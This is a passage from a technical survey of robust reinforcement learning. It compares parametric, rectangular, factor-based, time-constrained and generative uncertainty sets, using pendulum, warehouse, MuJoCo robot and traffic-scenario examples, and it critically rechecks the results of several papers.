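Suppose the mass lies between 0.8 and 1.2 kilograms and the length between 0.95 and 1.05 metres. When a one-metre pendulum hangs straight down, a torque of 5 newton metres applied for 0.02 seconds adds 0.125 radians per second to its velocity if the mass is 0.8 kilograms, and 0.083 if it is 1.2. Without torque, the mass makes no difference because it cancels out of the gravity term. The equations therefore determine the size and direction of the perturbation in every state, whereas a ball needs a radius for each state. No mass or length makes the pendulum jump to a distant angle. The set also contains shifted dynamics, which a KL ball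 around the same simulator excludes because the simulator has no randomness.

The ranges can come from direct measurement, for example with a scale and a ruler of known tolerances, or from system identification, which fits the parameters to recorded motion. For small swings, the period of a free pendulum is $2\pi\sqrt{\ell/g}$, so a 1 per cent error in the timing gives an error of about 2 per cent in the length. Free swings do not depend on the mass, so an engineer has to apply a known torque to find it. The torque's effect depends only on the product $m\ell^2$.

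Separate ranges can therefore include combinations that the data exclude. Suppose torque tests show that $m\ell^2$ is almost exactly 1, while the length is known only to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 metres, so the mass must lie between 0.91 and 1.11 kilograms. A box built from these two ranges also contains a light mass on a short rod, with $m\ell^2=0.82$, and a heavy mass on a long rod, with $m\ell^2=1.22$. A set that follows the curve $m=1/\ell^2$ excludes both. Zouitine and colleagues mention a similar result for estimated transition probabilities. With enough data, the smallest confidence sets are ellipsoids that link the errors in different states, so they are not rectangular.

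### The precedent in control engineering

Control engineers faced the choice between norm balls and structured sets decades earlier, when designing feedback loops to remain stable even if the model of the machine is wrong. With unstructured uncertainty, the error can be any system whose gain is below a bound, so the set is a norm ball. With structured uncertainty, each uncertain component has its own error, and components with no physical connection cannot affect each other through these errors.

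Consider a loop with two uncertain components. The input to component A is ten times the error signal from component B, and the input to B is a tenth of the error signal from A. If each error depends only on its own component's input, a signal that travels once round the loop is multiplied by

$$\delta_A\times 0.1\times\delta_B\times 10=\delta_A\delta_B,$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the gains of the two errors. The loop is safe as long as both gains are below 1. An unstructured set also lets B's error respond directly to A's input. A gain of 0.1 on that path is enough to reach the edge of instability, because the signal returns to A ten times larger. If no such path exists in the machine, the unstructured test understates the safe error by a factor of ten.

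In 1982, John Doyle introduced the structured singular value, whose reciprocal is the size of the smallest error with the permitted structure that can make the loop unstable. Computing the structured singular value exactly is hard in general, so engineers work with upper and lower bounds. They also distinguish between parameters that are constant, those that change at a limited rate and those that can change arbitrarily fast, because a loop that is stable at every fixed value of a parameter may become unstable when the parameter switches quickly.

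### Averaging over the range or training for its worst point

Given the same range of parameters, domain randomisation and robust training can select different policies. Suppose an energetic controller scores 100 on pendulums of up to 1.15 kilograms and 0 on heavier ones, while a gentle controller scores 80 on all of them. With masses spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 kilograms, the energetic controller averages 87.5, so domain randomisation selects it. Robust training selects the gentle one, because its worst score is 80 rather than 0. Unlike the average, the worst case doesn't depend on how often the designer expects each mass to occur, only on which masses are in the set, so it is very sensitive to where the range ends.

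Two deep-learning methods search for the worst case in different ways. In Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), the adversary originally applied forces to the robot, but Zouitine and colleagues let it set the physical parameters instead. The agent and the adversary have separate critics, which are networks that estimate the future return, and the agent's critic does not receive the parameters. M2TD3, which Tanabe and colleagues published in 2022, gives the critic the parameters $\psi$ as an extra input, so a search over $\psi$ can find the values that lower the estimated return the most. M2TD3 keeps several candidates for the worst parameters, which reduces the risk that the search settles on a local minimum of the estimated return.

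### An adversary that chooses again at every step

A parametric set links the dynamics of different states. For example, a pendulum has the same mass at every angle. This link holds only if the adversary must keep the same parameters throughout an episode. Zouitine and colleagues point out that the main robust deep-learning methods define the set with parameters but let the adversary choose new values at each step.

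Suppose the pendulum swings without friction or torque, so that at any constant length the height of its swing stays the same. An adversary that can change the length at every step can make the rod 0.95 metres long whenever the pendulum is falling and 1.05 metres long whenever it is rising. The pull is then stronger on the way down than on the way up, which makes each half-swing about 5 per cent wider than the last. After ten full swings, the angle is about 2.7 times as wide. No single pendulum in the set could produce this whole sequence, even though each step is possible for some pendulum in the set.

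*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves a general version of this for problems with finitely many states and actions. Take any uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and let the adversary pick a new member at each step after it sees the current state and action. Its options at $(s,a)$ are then the distributions $P(s,a)$ that occur in some member of $\mathcal{P}$, and its choices elsewhere do not restrict them. The rectangular hull, which the work calls the rectangular extension, collects all the combinations that can result:

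$$\text{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{P})=\prod_{(s,a)}\{P(s,a):P\in\mathcal{P}\}.$$

The hull is the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$. For a policy that uses the same rule at every step, the worst return against the changing adversary equals the worst return over the hull with fixed dynamics. For the pendulum, the hull contains a single fixed model in which the rod's length depends on the direction of motion. A designer who excludes such a model from $\mathcal{P}$ but trains against this adversary gets the same robust policy as if the model had been included.

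If the adversary sees the state but not the action, the same result holds for the s-rectangular hull. In both cases, the agent gains nothing from remembering the past. Memory helped in the earlier two-model example only because the model stayed fixed. If the adversary can change the model before every attempt, taking each action half the time is optimal for the agent.

### What the adversary should not see

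The adversary's information is itself part of the claim about what can happen. In the warehouse example, the adversary should not see the order before it sets the demand. Suppose the warehouse buys units at 6 and sells them at 10, loses the value of any unsold unit, and pays a penalty of 3 for each unit of demand it cannot meet. Suppliers offer lots of 80 or 120 units, and demand is also either 80 or 120. The profits are:

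| Order | Demand of 80 | Demand of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 320 | 200 |
| 120 | 80 | 480 |

If the adversary sees the order before setting the demand, the warehouse can guarantee a profit of only 200, by ordering 80 units. If the adversary has to set the demand first, the warehouse can guarantee an expected profit of about 265 by ordering the large lot with probability 3/13. This gain from randomizing depends on the fixed lot sizes. If the warehouse could order any amount, ordering about 89 units would guarantee nearly the same profit even against an adversary that sees the order.

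The same objection applies to the warehouse's stock, which is part of the state. Suppose an unreliable supplier delivers 80 or 120 units with equal probability. An adversary that sees the delivery before setting demand can reduce the average profit to (200 + 80)/2 = 140. An adversary that does not see the delivery does best by always choosing low demand, which gives an average profit of (320 + 80)/2 = 200. The second adversary's choices remain linked across states because it must set the same demand for both stock levels.

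*Robust Markov Decision Processes* treats this kind of adversary separately. The adversary chooses a whole member of $\mathcal{P}$ before it sees the current state, although it knows all the earlier states and actions. The hull result does not hold in general for this case, and the agent's best policy may have to change over time. In a four-state example, the best fixed policy guarantees 0.3, while a policy that uses different probabilities at the first step guarantees 0.3125.

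Hiding the state protects the link only if the state is hard to predict. In another example from the same work, the agent earns 1 for staying in its current state and 0 for moving to the other one. One model always sends the agent to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the set contains these two models and all their mixtures. With a discount factor of 0.9, every fixed member of the set gives a return of at least about 5. An adversary that alternates between the two models reduces the return to zero. It doesn't need to see the current state, because its last choice determined it. The simulated pendulum is just as predictable, so an adversary that knows the last angle and velocity can still time its changes to the rod.

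### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, link states through the construction of the set rather than through the adversary's timing. They have in mind cases such as a patient's health, where the same genetic and demographic factors affect the transitions from every state of illness. In their factor model, each transition distribution is a mixture of $r$ uncertain distributions:

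$$P(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{s,a}\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in\mathcal{W}_i.$$

The weights $u^i_{s,a}$ are known, non-negative and sum to one. The factors $w_1,\dots,w_r$ are distributions over next states, and the adversary chooses each from its own set $\mathcal{W}_i$. If two state-action pairs use the same factor, one choice changes both of them. Goyal and Grand-Clement call this $r$-rectangularity and give an efficient algorithm for finding an optimal robust policy. At each pass, it finds the worst value of each factor and then updates the value of each state:

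$$\beta_i=\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}_i}\sum_{s'}w(s')V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{s,a}\,\beta_i\right].$$

The minimisation for a factor does not involve $s$ or $a$, so the same distribution is worst for every state-action pair that uses the factor. This makes the algorithm fast, but it also removes the benefit of linking the pairs through shared factors, because an adversary that could choose a different version of the factor for every pair would still choose the same one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, which Grand-Clément wrote eight years later, accordingly states that a factor set and its (s,a)-rectangular hull give the same Bellman equation when rewards do not depend on the next state. When rewards do depend on the next state, the worst version of a factor can differ between pairs, so the link matters, but the problem becomes computationally hard in general.

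Rewards in the 2018 experiments depend only on the current state and action, so the link cannot explain the results. One experiment concerned a machine that deteriorates over eight stages and can be repaired. With the best return under the nominal model set to 100, the same nominal policy had the following worst-case returns, where $\tau$ limits the change in any single probability:

| $\tau$ | Factor set | s-rectangular set |
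|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.40 | 91.74 |
| 0.07 | 92.21 | 88.56 |
| 0.09 | 90.04 | 85.46 |

Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the factor set is less conservative, but the two sets also have different budgets. With ten states, the changes to each factor may add up to $\sqrt{10}\,\tau$, while the two actions in each state of the s-rectangular set share a budget of $\sqrt{20}\,\tau$. The nominal policy takes only one action in each state, so the adversary can use the whole shared budget on that action, which is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ times the budget for each factor. The loss of return is 1.46 to 1.48 times as large in the s-rectangular set as in the factor set, so the larger budget could account for most of the difference.

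In this experiment, the robust policy for the factor set was identical to the nominal policy. In a second experiment, on drug doses for patients in six states of health, the two policies differed at the two larger values of $\tau$. At $\tau=0.09$, the factor policy averaged 73.8 over 10,000 randomly perturbed models, compared with 64.9 for the s-rectangular policy. Random draws mostly test average performance, which usually favours the less cautious policy.

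The 12 factors for the machine's 20 state-action pairs came from a numerical decomposition of the nominal probabilities and do not correspond to physical causes. The pendulum does not fit the model either, because its next velocity depends on $1/(m\ell^2)$ and the simulator does not mix a fixed list of distributions.

### A limit on the speed of change

Zouitine and colleagues restrict the adversary over time instead. In a time-constrained robust MDP, the parameters can change by at most $L$ at each step:

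$$\lVert\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\rVert\le L.$$

One example is a pendulum rod that wears down or stretches. The parameters are constant if $L=0$, while the adversary can move anywhere in $\Psi$ at each step if $L$ is as large as the widest distance across $\Psi$. Suppose the pendulum's length can change by one millimetre in each step of 0.02 seconds. A quarter of a swing takes about 25 steps, so the adversary can change the length by only 2.5 centimetres before it has to reverse direction. For small angles, the motion then widens by about 17 per cent over ten full swings, instead of 170 per cent.

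This limit makes the problem depend on history, because the worst parameters available now depend on the previous ones. Zouitine and colleagues restore the usual structure by adding the parameters to the state. The adversary's move is now a change $b$ from a ball of radius $L$, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s,\psi)}\;\min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s',\psi+b)\right],$$

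where the agent draws $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid s,\psi)$ and the next state $s'$ follows $p_{\psi+b}(\cdot\mid s,a)$. Repeated passes converge to a single value function, and the original set does not have to be rectangular. The result on rectangular hulls does not bring the excluded sequences back, because it assumes that every member of the set is available at every step. The cost lies in the larger state. Splitting each of three parameters into ten values would multiply the size of a value table by 1,000, although a neural network needs only three more inputs.

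A real machine may not be able to observe its own mass or friction, so there are three versions of the method:

- **Oracle-TC** gives the agent the current parameters. The convergence proof covers only this version.
- **Stacked-TC** gives the agent the previous state and action, from which it may be able to infer the parameters. For the pendulum, one transition provides one equation with two unknowns, so it cannot separate mass from length.
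- **Vanilla TC** gives the agent only the current state. The best policy may then need memory, which this version lacks.

For the versions that do not see the parameters, Zouitine and colleagues prove that the robust return changes by at most $L'$ per step, where

$$L'=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r.$$

Here $L_P$ limits the change per step in each transition distribution, measured by the $L_1$ norm, and $L_r$ limits the change in each reward. The bound is very loose. With the discount factor of 0.99 from the paper's experiments and $L_P=0.001$, it allows the return to change by 9.9 per step, although the return cannot exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In a simulator without randomness, even a tiny change in mass moves all the probability to a different next state, so $L_P$ is 2, the largest possible value, and the bound is useless.

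The constraint also reintroduces a norm ball, this time on the parameter changes $b$, so the rod can recover from wear as quickly as it wore down. A single $L$ limits the changes in all the parameters, after each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A designer who knows that a fuel tank only empties, and how fast, could replace the ball with a one-sided limit for the fuel level.

### Five simulated robots

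Zouitine and colleagues tested the three versions on five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and a humanoid that has to stand up. They varied three parameters for each robot, either three masses or two masses and ground friction. TC-RARL and TC-M2TD3 are time-constrained versions of RARL and M2TD3, and every method builds on TD3, a standard non-robust algorithm. Each method trained for five million steps with ten random seeds.

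The scores use a scale on which TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. In one test, a newly trained adversary changed the parameters by at most 0.001 of their range per step. The other two tests held the parameters constant at each of 1,000 points on a grid and reported the worst point and the average. The scores over all five robots were:

| Method | Slowly changing worst case | Constant, worst point | Constant, average |
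|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-TC-M2TD3 | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| Stacked-TC-M2TD3 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| TC-M2TD3 (vanilla) | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| TC-RARL (vanilla) | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TC-M2TD3 did much better than M2TD3 and domain randomisation when the parameters changed slowly, and it matched M2TD3 when the parameters stayed fixed at their worst values. An M2TD3 agent that could see the parameters but trained against an unrestricted adversary scored 1.39 in the slow test, compared with 3.07 for Oracle-TC-M2TD3, so the extra information does not explain the gain. Each time-constrained version took about 16 hours to train, the same as M2TD3.

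The aggregate does not show that TC-M2TD3 failed on Ant. At the worst constant parameter setting, it scored between 1.19 and 1.49 on the other four robots but −0.06 on Ant, where its return was −271, compared with 2,323 for M2TD3 and −124 for TD3. Limiting how fast the parameters could change had removed protection that M2TD3 provides on Ant.

A comparison of the tests suggests why. The slow test seems to take the worst case over the drift but an average over the starting parameters. Constant parameters satisfy the limit for any value of $L$, so an adversary that could also choose the starting parameters could hold the worst point for the whole episode. Yet against the slow adversary, TC-M2TD3 earned 7,181 on Ant, far above its return of −271 at the worst constant point and close to its average of 7,367 over the grid. M2TD3 earned slightly more against the slow adversary (5,622) than on average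 (5,577). If training also averaged over the starting parameters, a bad corner of the range would carry little weight, much as it does under domain randomisation, which scored 0.06 at Ant's worst constant point.

The 2.90 and the 1.47 also depend on how the scores were scaled. On the humanoid, the unscaled returns in the slow test are 102,839 for M2TD3 and 104,877 for TD3. By the paper's formula, M2TD3 should score −1 on this robot, not 1. Without the humanoid, the average is 2.62 for TC-M2TD3 and 1.62 for domain randomisation. The ranking of the three versions also changes. Oracle-TC averages 3.41, Stacked-TC 2.98 and vanilla TC 2.62, so agents with more information do better, as expected.

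Unscaled returns avoid this problem:

| Robot | TC-M2TD3 | Domain randomisation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,181 | 7,247 | −1% |
| HalfCheetah | 6,516 | 4,986 | +31% |
| Hopper | 2,511 | 1,642 | +53% |
| Humanoid | 129,183 | 109,618 | +18% |
| Walker | 4,964 | 4,380 | +13% |

TC-M2TD3 still leads on four of the five robots, but by a smaller margin than the scaled scores suggest. It is less clear how much of that lead comes from the speed limit, because Zouitine and colleagues also simplified M2TD3 when they added the limit, replacing its list of candidate parameters with a trained adversary. TC-RARL did far better than RARL but only about as well as domain randomisation in the slow test.

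The experiments also included parameters that followed fixed patterns, such as random, linear and cosine changes. Vanilla or stacked agents beat all the baselines on all five robots for most patterns, and on four of the five for the random and linear patterns. In the random pattern, the parameters could move by up to 0.1 of their range per step, a hundred times the limit used in training. The agents' performance therefore did not depend on changes being as slow as in training.

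The ranges in these experiments were not realistic. The mass of one of Ant's front legs could vary from 0.01 to 3, which is up to 75 times its reference value of 0.04. The listed reference mass of Hopper's torso, 3.53, lies outside its range of 0.1 to 3, so the set did not contain the nominal model. Even the "slow" adversary could move a parameter across its whole range within a 1,000-step episode, which is less than a minute of simulated time. A robot might lose grip that quickly on a wet floor, but its torso would not become many times heavier. The experiments therefore support limiting how fast parameters change, but not the particular ranges or speeds.

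## Can a generative model supply plausible worst cases?

A parametric set is only as realistic as the ranges its designer chooses, and some systems can't be described by a few parameters. A self-driving car's dynamics, for example, include the behaviour of every other driver. A generative model can learn what tends to happen in such a system from recorded trajectories (sequences of states, actions and rewards). A search then looks through the trajectories the model can generate for ones in which the policy performs poorly. The model is meant to keep these worst cases plausible.

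### Learned perturbation sets

An early version of this idea comes from image recognition. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of examples in which one is a perturbed version of the other, such as the same room under two lamps. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise each perturbation as a short list of numbers $z$ and to reproduce the perturbed image from $z$ and the original $x$. If $g$ is the part that produces the image, the learned set is

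$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{g(z,x):\lVert z\rVert\le\epsilon\}.$$

This is still a norm ball, but it contains values of $z$, which the network turns into fog, blur or a change of light. In a version for dynamics, $x$ would be a state and an action, $g$ would produce the next state, and $z$ would stand for unmeasured conditions such as friction. The pairs would have to show the same state and action under different conditions. Such pairs are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect on a real machine.

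Wong and Kolter propose two tests for a learned set. The set should contain a close match for each recorded perturbation, and recorded perturbations should be likely when $z$ is drawn at random. They prove that a well-trained autoencoder passes both. But neither test rules out implausible members. A large enough ordinary ball passes the first, and the second averages over random draws, so a few implausible images hardly affect the result even though an adversary needs only one.

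They trained classifiers on small photographs with 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur:

| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images | On three unseen corruptions | Under the worst corruption in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned set, worst case | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |
| Learned set, random draws | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Recorded corruptions | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| $L_2$ ball | 74.4% | 82.8% | 20.6% |
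| $L_\infty$ ball | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |

The first two methods have an advantage in the last column because they were trained on the set used for that test. Wong and Kolter also caution that the ball-based methods have different goals and use different data. On ordinary corruptions, training on random draws from the learned set worked as well as training on worst cases, so searching for worst cases helped only against an adversary. In a second experiment, on lighting, worst-case training raised accuracy under the most harmful lighting from 27.1 to 35.4 per cent, compared with training on the recorded images, but lowered accuracy under recorded lighting from 45.2 to 41.7 per cent.

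### The worst fraction of trajectories

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) introduces AD-RRL, a method that generates whole trajectories instead of single perturbations. AD-RRL aims to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean return of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories. CVaR is the mean return of the worst tenth when $\alpha=0.1$ and the ordinary expected return when $\alpha=1$.

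CVaR also has a dual form, in which an adversary multiplies the probability of each trajectory $\tau$ by a weight $\xi(\tau)$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\xi(\tau)Z(\tau)\right],\qquad 0\le\xi(\tau)\le\frac1\alpha,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi(\tau)]=1.$$

Here $Z(\tau)$ is the return, and the averages are over trajectories under the nominal dynamics. The adversary lowers the average return most by giving the worst trajectories the full weight of $1/\alpha$ until their new probabilities sum to one. With $\alpha=0.1$, no trajectory becomes more than ten times as likely. Trajectories with zero probability stay at zero, so the reweighted distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal one.

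For the drone's single step, $\alpha=0.5$ allows the adversary to double the probability of "low" to 0.2. The value is then 9.6, the same as under the KL ball, and the probability of "crash" stays at zero. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can raise the probability of "low" to 1, so the value is 8.

The bound is less severe over a longer flight because one budget covers all the steps. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) relate CVaR to an adversary who multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors $\delta_t$, subject to

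$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\frac1\alpha$$

along every possible path. Suppose the drone has a 10 per cent chance of sinking at each of ten steps, independently, and each sink costs 2 points. It sinks once per flight on average, and about 2.8 times in the worst tenth of flights. A rectangular adversary that could multiply the chance by ten at every step would make it sink all ten times, which has a nominal probability of one in ten billion.

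### Do the weights describe a single environment?

The reweighted flights generally don't come from any fixed dynamics. In the drone example, the worst tenth consists of all the flights with three or more sinks and some of those with two. A flight in this group with only one sink after nine steps must therefore sink on the last step. A flight with three sinks by then is already in the group, so its chance of sinking on the last step remains 10 per cent. The drone's state and action may be the same in both cases, but the transition probabilities depend on how often it has sunk before, which they don't in real air.

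Chow and colleagues state their result for factors that depend only on the time and the previous state, but their proof lets the weight be any function of the whole path. The equality therefore requires, in general, an adversary that can respond to the history. Their algorithm tracks this history with one extra number $y$, which starts at $\alpha$. If the adversary multiplies a transition's probability by $\xi$, the algorithm multiplies $y$ by $\xi$ too. Once $y$ reaches 1, the adversary has used up its budget and the nominal probabilities apply again.

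CVaR also does not distinguish bad luck from a wrong model. Even if the designer knows the dynamics exactly, the worst tenth of flights is worse than the average. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) separates the two by starting from a belief over possible models. The adversary reweights both this belief and the transitions, under a shared budget of $1/\alpha$. If it could reweight only the belief, each episode would follow one consistent model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) instead takes the worst CVaR over an uncertainty set of transition models, so its protection against model error does not depend only on reweighting.

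In AD-RRL's experiments, the MuJoCo simulator computes the next state deterministically, so trajectories differ only because of their starting states and randomness in the policy's actions. Reweighting true trajectories can favor unlucky starts and actions, but it cannot produce trajectories from a robot with a heavier torso. The CVaR set therefore excludes the altered robot for every $\alpha$ above zero, as does a KL ball around a deterministic simulator.

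### Steering a diffusion model towards low returns

AD-RRL generates trajectories with a diffusion model instead of reweighting true trajectories directly. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in many small steps. Because it generates a whole trajectory at once, it accumulates less error than a model that predicts one state at a time and feeds each prediction into the next.

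Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the nominal environment, and the algorithm stores the resulting trajectories.
2. The diffusion model trains on the stored data, while a second network learns to predict a trajectory's return.
3. Starting from stored states, the diffusion model generates ten-step trajectories, with guidance towards low returns.
4. The policy trains on the generated trajectories with advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method.

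The guidance acts on each noise-removal step. Without it, step $i$ draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. The algorithm computes the gradient $g_i$ of the predicted return, which points in the direction of the fastest increase, and moves the mean the other way:

$$\mu_i\;\longrightarrow\;\mu_i-c_i\Sigma_i g_i,\qquad c_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\log\eta_i}{g_i^\top\Sigma_i g_i}},\qquad \eta_i=\left(\frac1\alpha\right)^{1/N}.$$

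With $\alpha=0.1$ and $N=50$ steps, each shift is about 0.3 standard deviations. The guidance changes only the states. AD-RRL then generates actions that suit the policy, using a technique from PolyGRAD, the method it builds on.

This procedure only approximates CVaR. Membership in the worst tenth of trajectories is a yes-or-no condition, which provides no useful gradient. Foffano and colleagues replace it with the smooth factor $e^{-c_iZ}$, which favours low returns but has no cut-off.

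The proof that no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$ also has a gap. It evaluates the ratio of guided to unguided probability only at the shifted mean, but half of the guided samples fall beyond that mean in the harmful direction, where the ratio is larger. With $\alpha=0.1$, the claimed limit is 10. Under the formula above, the ratio for the full sequence of noise-removal steps exceeds 10 in half of all runs and exceeds 85 in about one in six. Many sequences can lead to the same trajectory, and averaging over them may lower its weight, but the proof does not show that the weight is at most 10.

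The formula does support a weaker guarantee. Each guided step has a KL divergence of $\log\eta_i$ from the unguided one, so the guided trajectory distribution has a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the unguided distribution, or 2.3 for $\alpha=0.1$. AD-RRL therefore searches within a KL ball centred on a learned model of trajectories.

The ten-step segment length further weakens the link to CVaR. The adversary gets a new budget for each segment, so nothing limits its total effect over a 1,000-step episode. The return predictor also counts only the rewards within the segment, so the guidance may not account for a stumble that leads to a fall 20 steps later.

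### Tests on simulated robots

Foffano and colleagues trained each method for 1.5 million steps on five MuJoCo tasks, with five runs per method. They then changed the physics and tested the policies without further training. They varied body mass, friction and gravity in Hopper and HalfCheetah; mass and friction in Walker; motor strength in Reacher; and gravity and the masses of the cart and pendulum in a pendulum-on-a-cart task. The comparison included PolyGRAD, M2TD3, domain randomisation, the non-robust algorithms PPO and TRPO, and CPPO, which adds a CVaR constraint to PPO.

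According to Foffano and colleagues, AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods across most of these changes. The paper shows the results only as curves, so it is hard to state the size of the gains. It gives exact figures for the unchanged environments, here as mean returns with standard errors:

| Task | AD-RRL | PolyGRAD | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,280 ± 14 | 3,347 ± 52 | 362 ± 14 | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,999 ± 432 |
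| HalfCheetah | 4,126 ± 247 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,408 ± 546 |
| Walker | 4,358 ± 187 | 3,489 ± 457 | 2,948 ± 599 | 2,385 ± 589 | 1,894 ± 349 |
| Reacher | −3.97 ± 0.13 | −4.48 ± 0.13 | −21.28 ± 5.75 | −15.80 ± 1.44 | −5.17 ± 0.57 |
| Pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 635 ± 192 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |

PolyGRAD is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of diffusion model without the adversarial guidance. It did slightly better than AD-RRL on the unchanged Hopper, but its return fell more when the physics changed, which is the usual trade-off between nominal and worst-case return. On Walker, AD-RRL's nominal return was higher by 868, about 1.8 standard errors of the difference. If this gain is real, PolyGRAD had not found the best policy for nominal conditions.

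The other robust methods may have had too little training. M2TD3 scored only 362 on Hopper, but Zouitine and colleagues had earlier trained it for five million steps. When Foffano and colleagues doubled the samples for the methods without a learned model, M2TD3 overtook AD-RRL on the altered Walker, although its Hopper score stayed low. Computing time also differed greatly, even at equal sample counts. AD-RRL took 92 hours per task on a data-centre graphics processor, while M2TD3 took two to three and a half hours and domain randomisation took half an hour, both on a laptop.

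However, AD-RRL trained only on the nominal physics, while M2TD3 and domain randomisation received ranges for some of the parameters that later changed. If AD-RRL's advantage holds up, a designer could gain some protection against changes in the physics without listing them in advance.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence on generative methods, although its benchmark does not include AD-RRL. Among methods that learn from a fixed log, those with generative models did best when the dynamics changed. The leading example, FWM, samples future trajectories without an adversary. Among methods that interact with a simulator, domain randomisation did best, and it does not search for worst cases either. These results, like Wong and Kolter's random draws, suggest that much of the benefit comes from varied, plausible training data. But the average lead of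 all robust methods over standard ones fell from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe.

### Where the model has little data

Foffano and colleagues want their trajectories to be either rare or from "unexplored regions of the domain". Both aims conflict with plausibility. A rare trajectory has at least some support in the data, but the diffusion model can only extrapolate in unexplored regions.

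Guidance makes this problem worse because it searches for low predicted returns without distinguishing dangerous situations from errors in the return network. Since every noise-removal step is Gaussian, the KL limit cannot exclude trajectories that no robot could follow. Foffano and colleagues also assume fairly smooth rewards and transitions, and acknowledge that the guidance may be inaccurate where this assumption fails. It probably fails when a foot strikes the floor.

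One suggested explanation for why AD-RRL weakens under extreme changes is that its trajectories remain plausible under the nominal dynamics. This is possible, but the experiments measure the policy's return, not whether its training trajectories were realistic. A direct test would replay the generated actions in the simulator from the same starting state and measure how far the resulting path diverges from the generated one. A second test would search for a mass, friction and gravity that reproduce the generated path. Without such tests, we can't tell whether the robustness to a heavier body comes from realistic changes in the dynamics, unphysical changes that happen to help, or more practice recovering from bad positions.

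*PROWL* (2026) trains a policy in Minecraft to find trajectories that a diffusion model predicts badly, then retrains the model on them. A KL constraint keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. When the constraint was weak, the policy learned to exploit the search objective instead of finding useful errors. *PROWL* does not test a robust control policy, but it shows that a learned model alone may not keep an adversarial search realistic.

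### Generated traffic

In traffic, a scenario can obey physics and still be unrealistic. For example, a lorry can swerve into the next lane to hit a car, but drivers almost never do this on purpose. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a recurring tension in which searching only for danger can produce unrealistic driving, while strict realism may leave the scenarios too easy.

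Several methods train driving policies on generated scenarios in a closed loop, where the policy's responses affect what happens next. *RCG* (2025) criticises two earlier methods, CAT and SEAL, for choosing other cars' behaviour mainly by how close it comes to a collision or how far it forces the policy off course. RCG bases its adversaries on patterns from real crashes. This grounds the dangerous behaviour in data, whereas a model of ordinary traffic has few crashes in its training data. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the generator adjustable after training and introduces its scenarios to the driving policy through a curriculum.

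A useful training scenario may have to allow a safe response as well as be realistic. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues that scenarios with no safe response disrupt learning and make the policy worse at completing journeys in normal traffic. The robust objective also cannot rank policies if every policy crashes in some scenario and gets the same minimal return, because they then all have the same robust value.

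*SaFeR* (2026) searches for dangerous driving scenarios that are realistic and in which a collision is avoidable. A model of human driving generates likely movements, and the search selects the dangerous ones. A second model, trained by offline reinforcement learning, estimates whether the car can still avoid a collision, and the search rejects scenarios where it cannot. SaFeR generates tests for driving systems, so it does not show that training on these scenarios produces a better policy. Requiring collisions to be avoidable can also exclude realistic events, since a car waiting at a red light may have no way to avoid being hit from behind.

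A library of generated worst cases may also go out of date as training changes the policy. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) reports that scenarios found by fine-tuning a generator with reinforcement learning mainly exposed the failures of one driving policy and did not transfer to others. The search therefore probably has to continue throughout training, as it does in AD-RRL, and each new search gives the adversary another chance to find errors in the generator.

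## Does the same problem arise when observations are perturbed?

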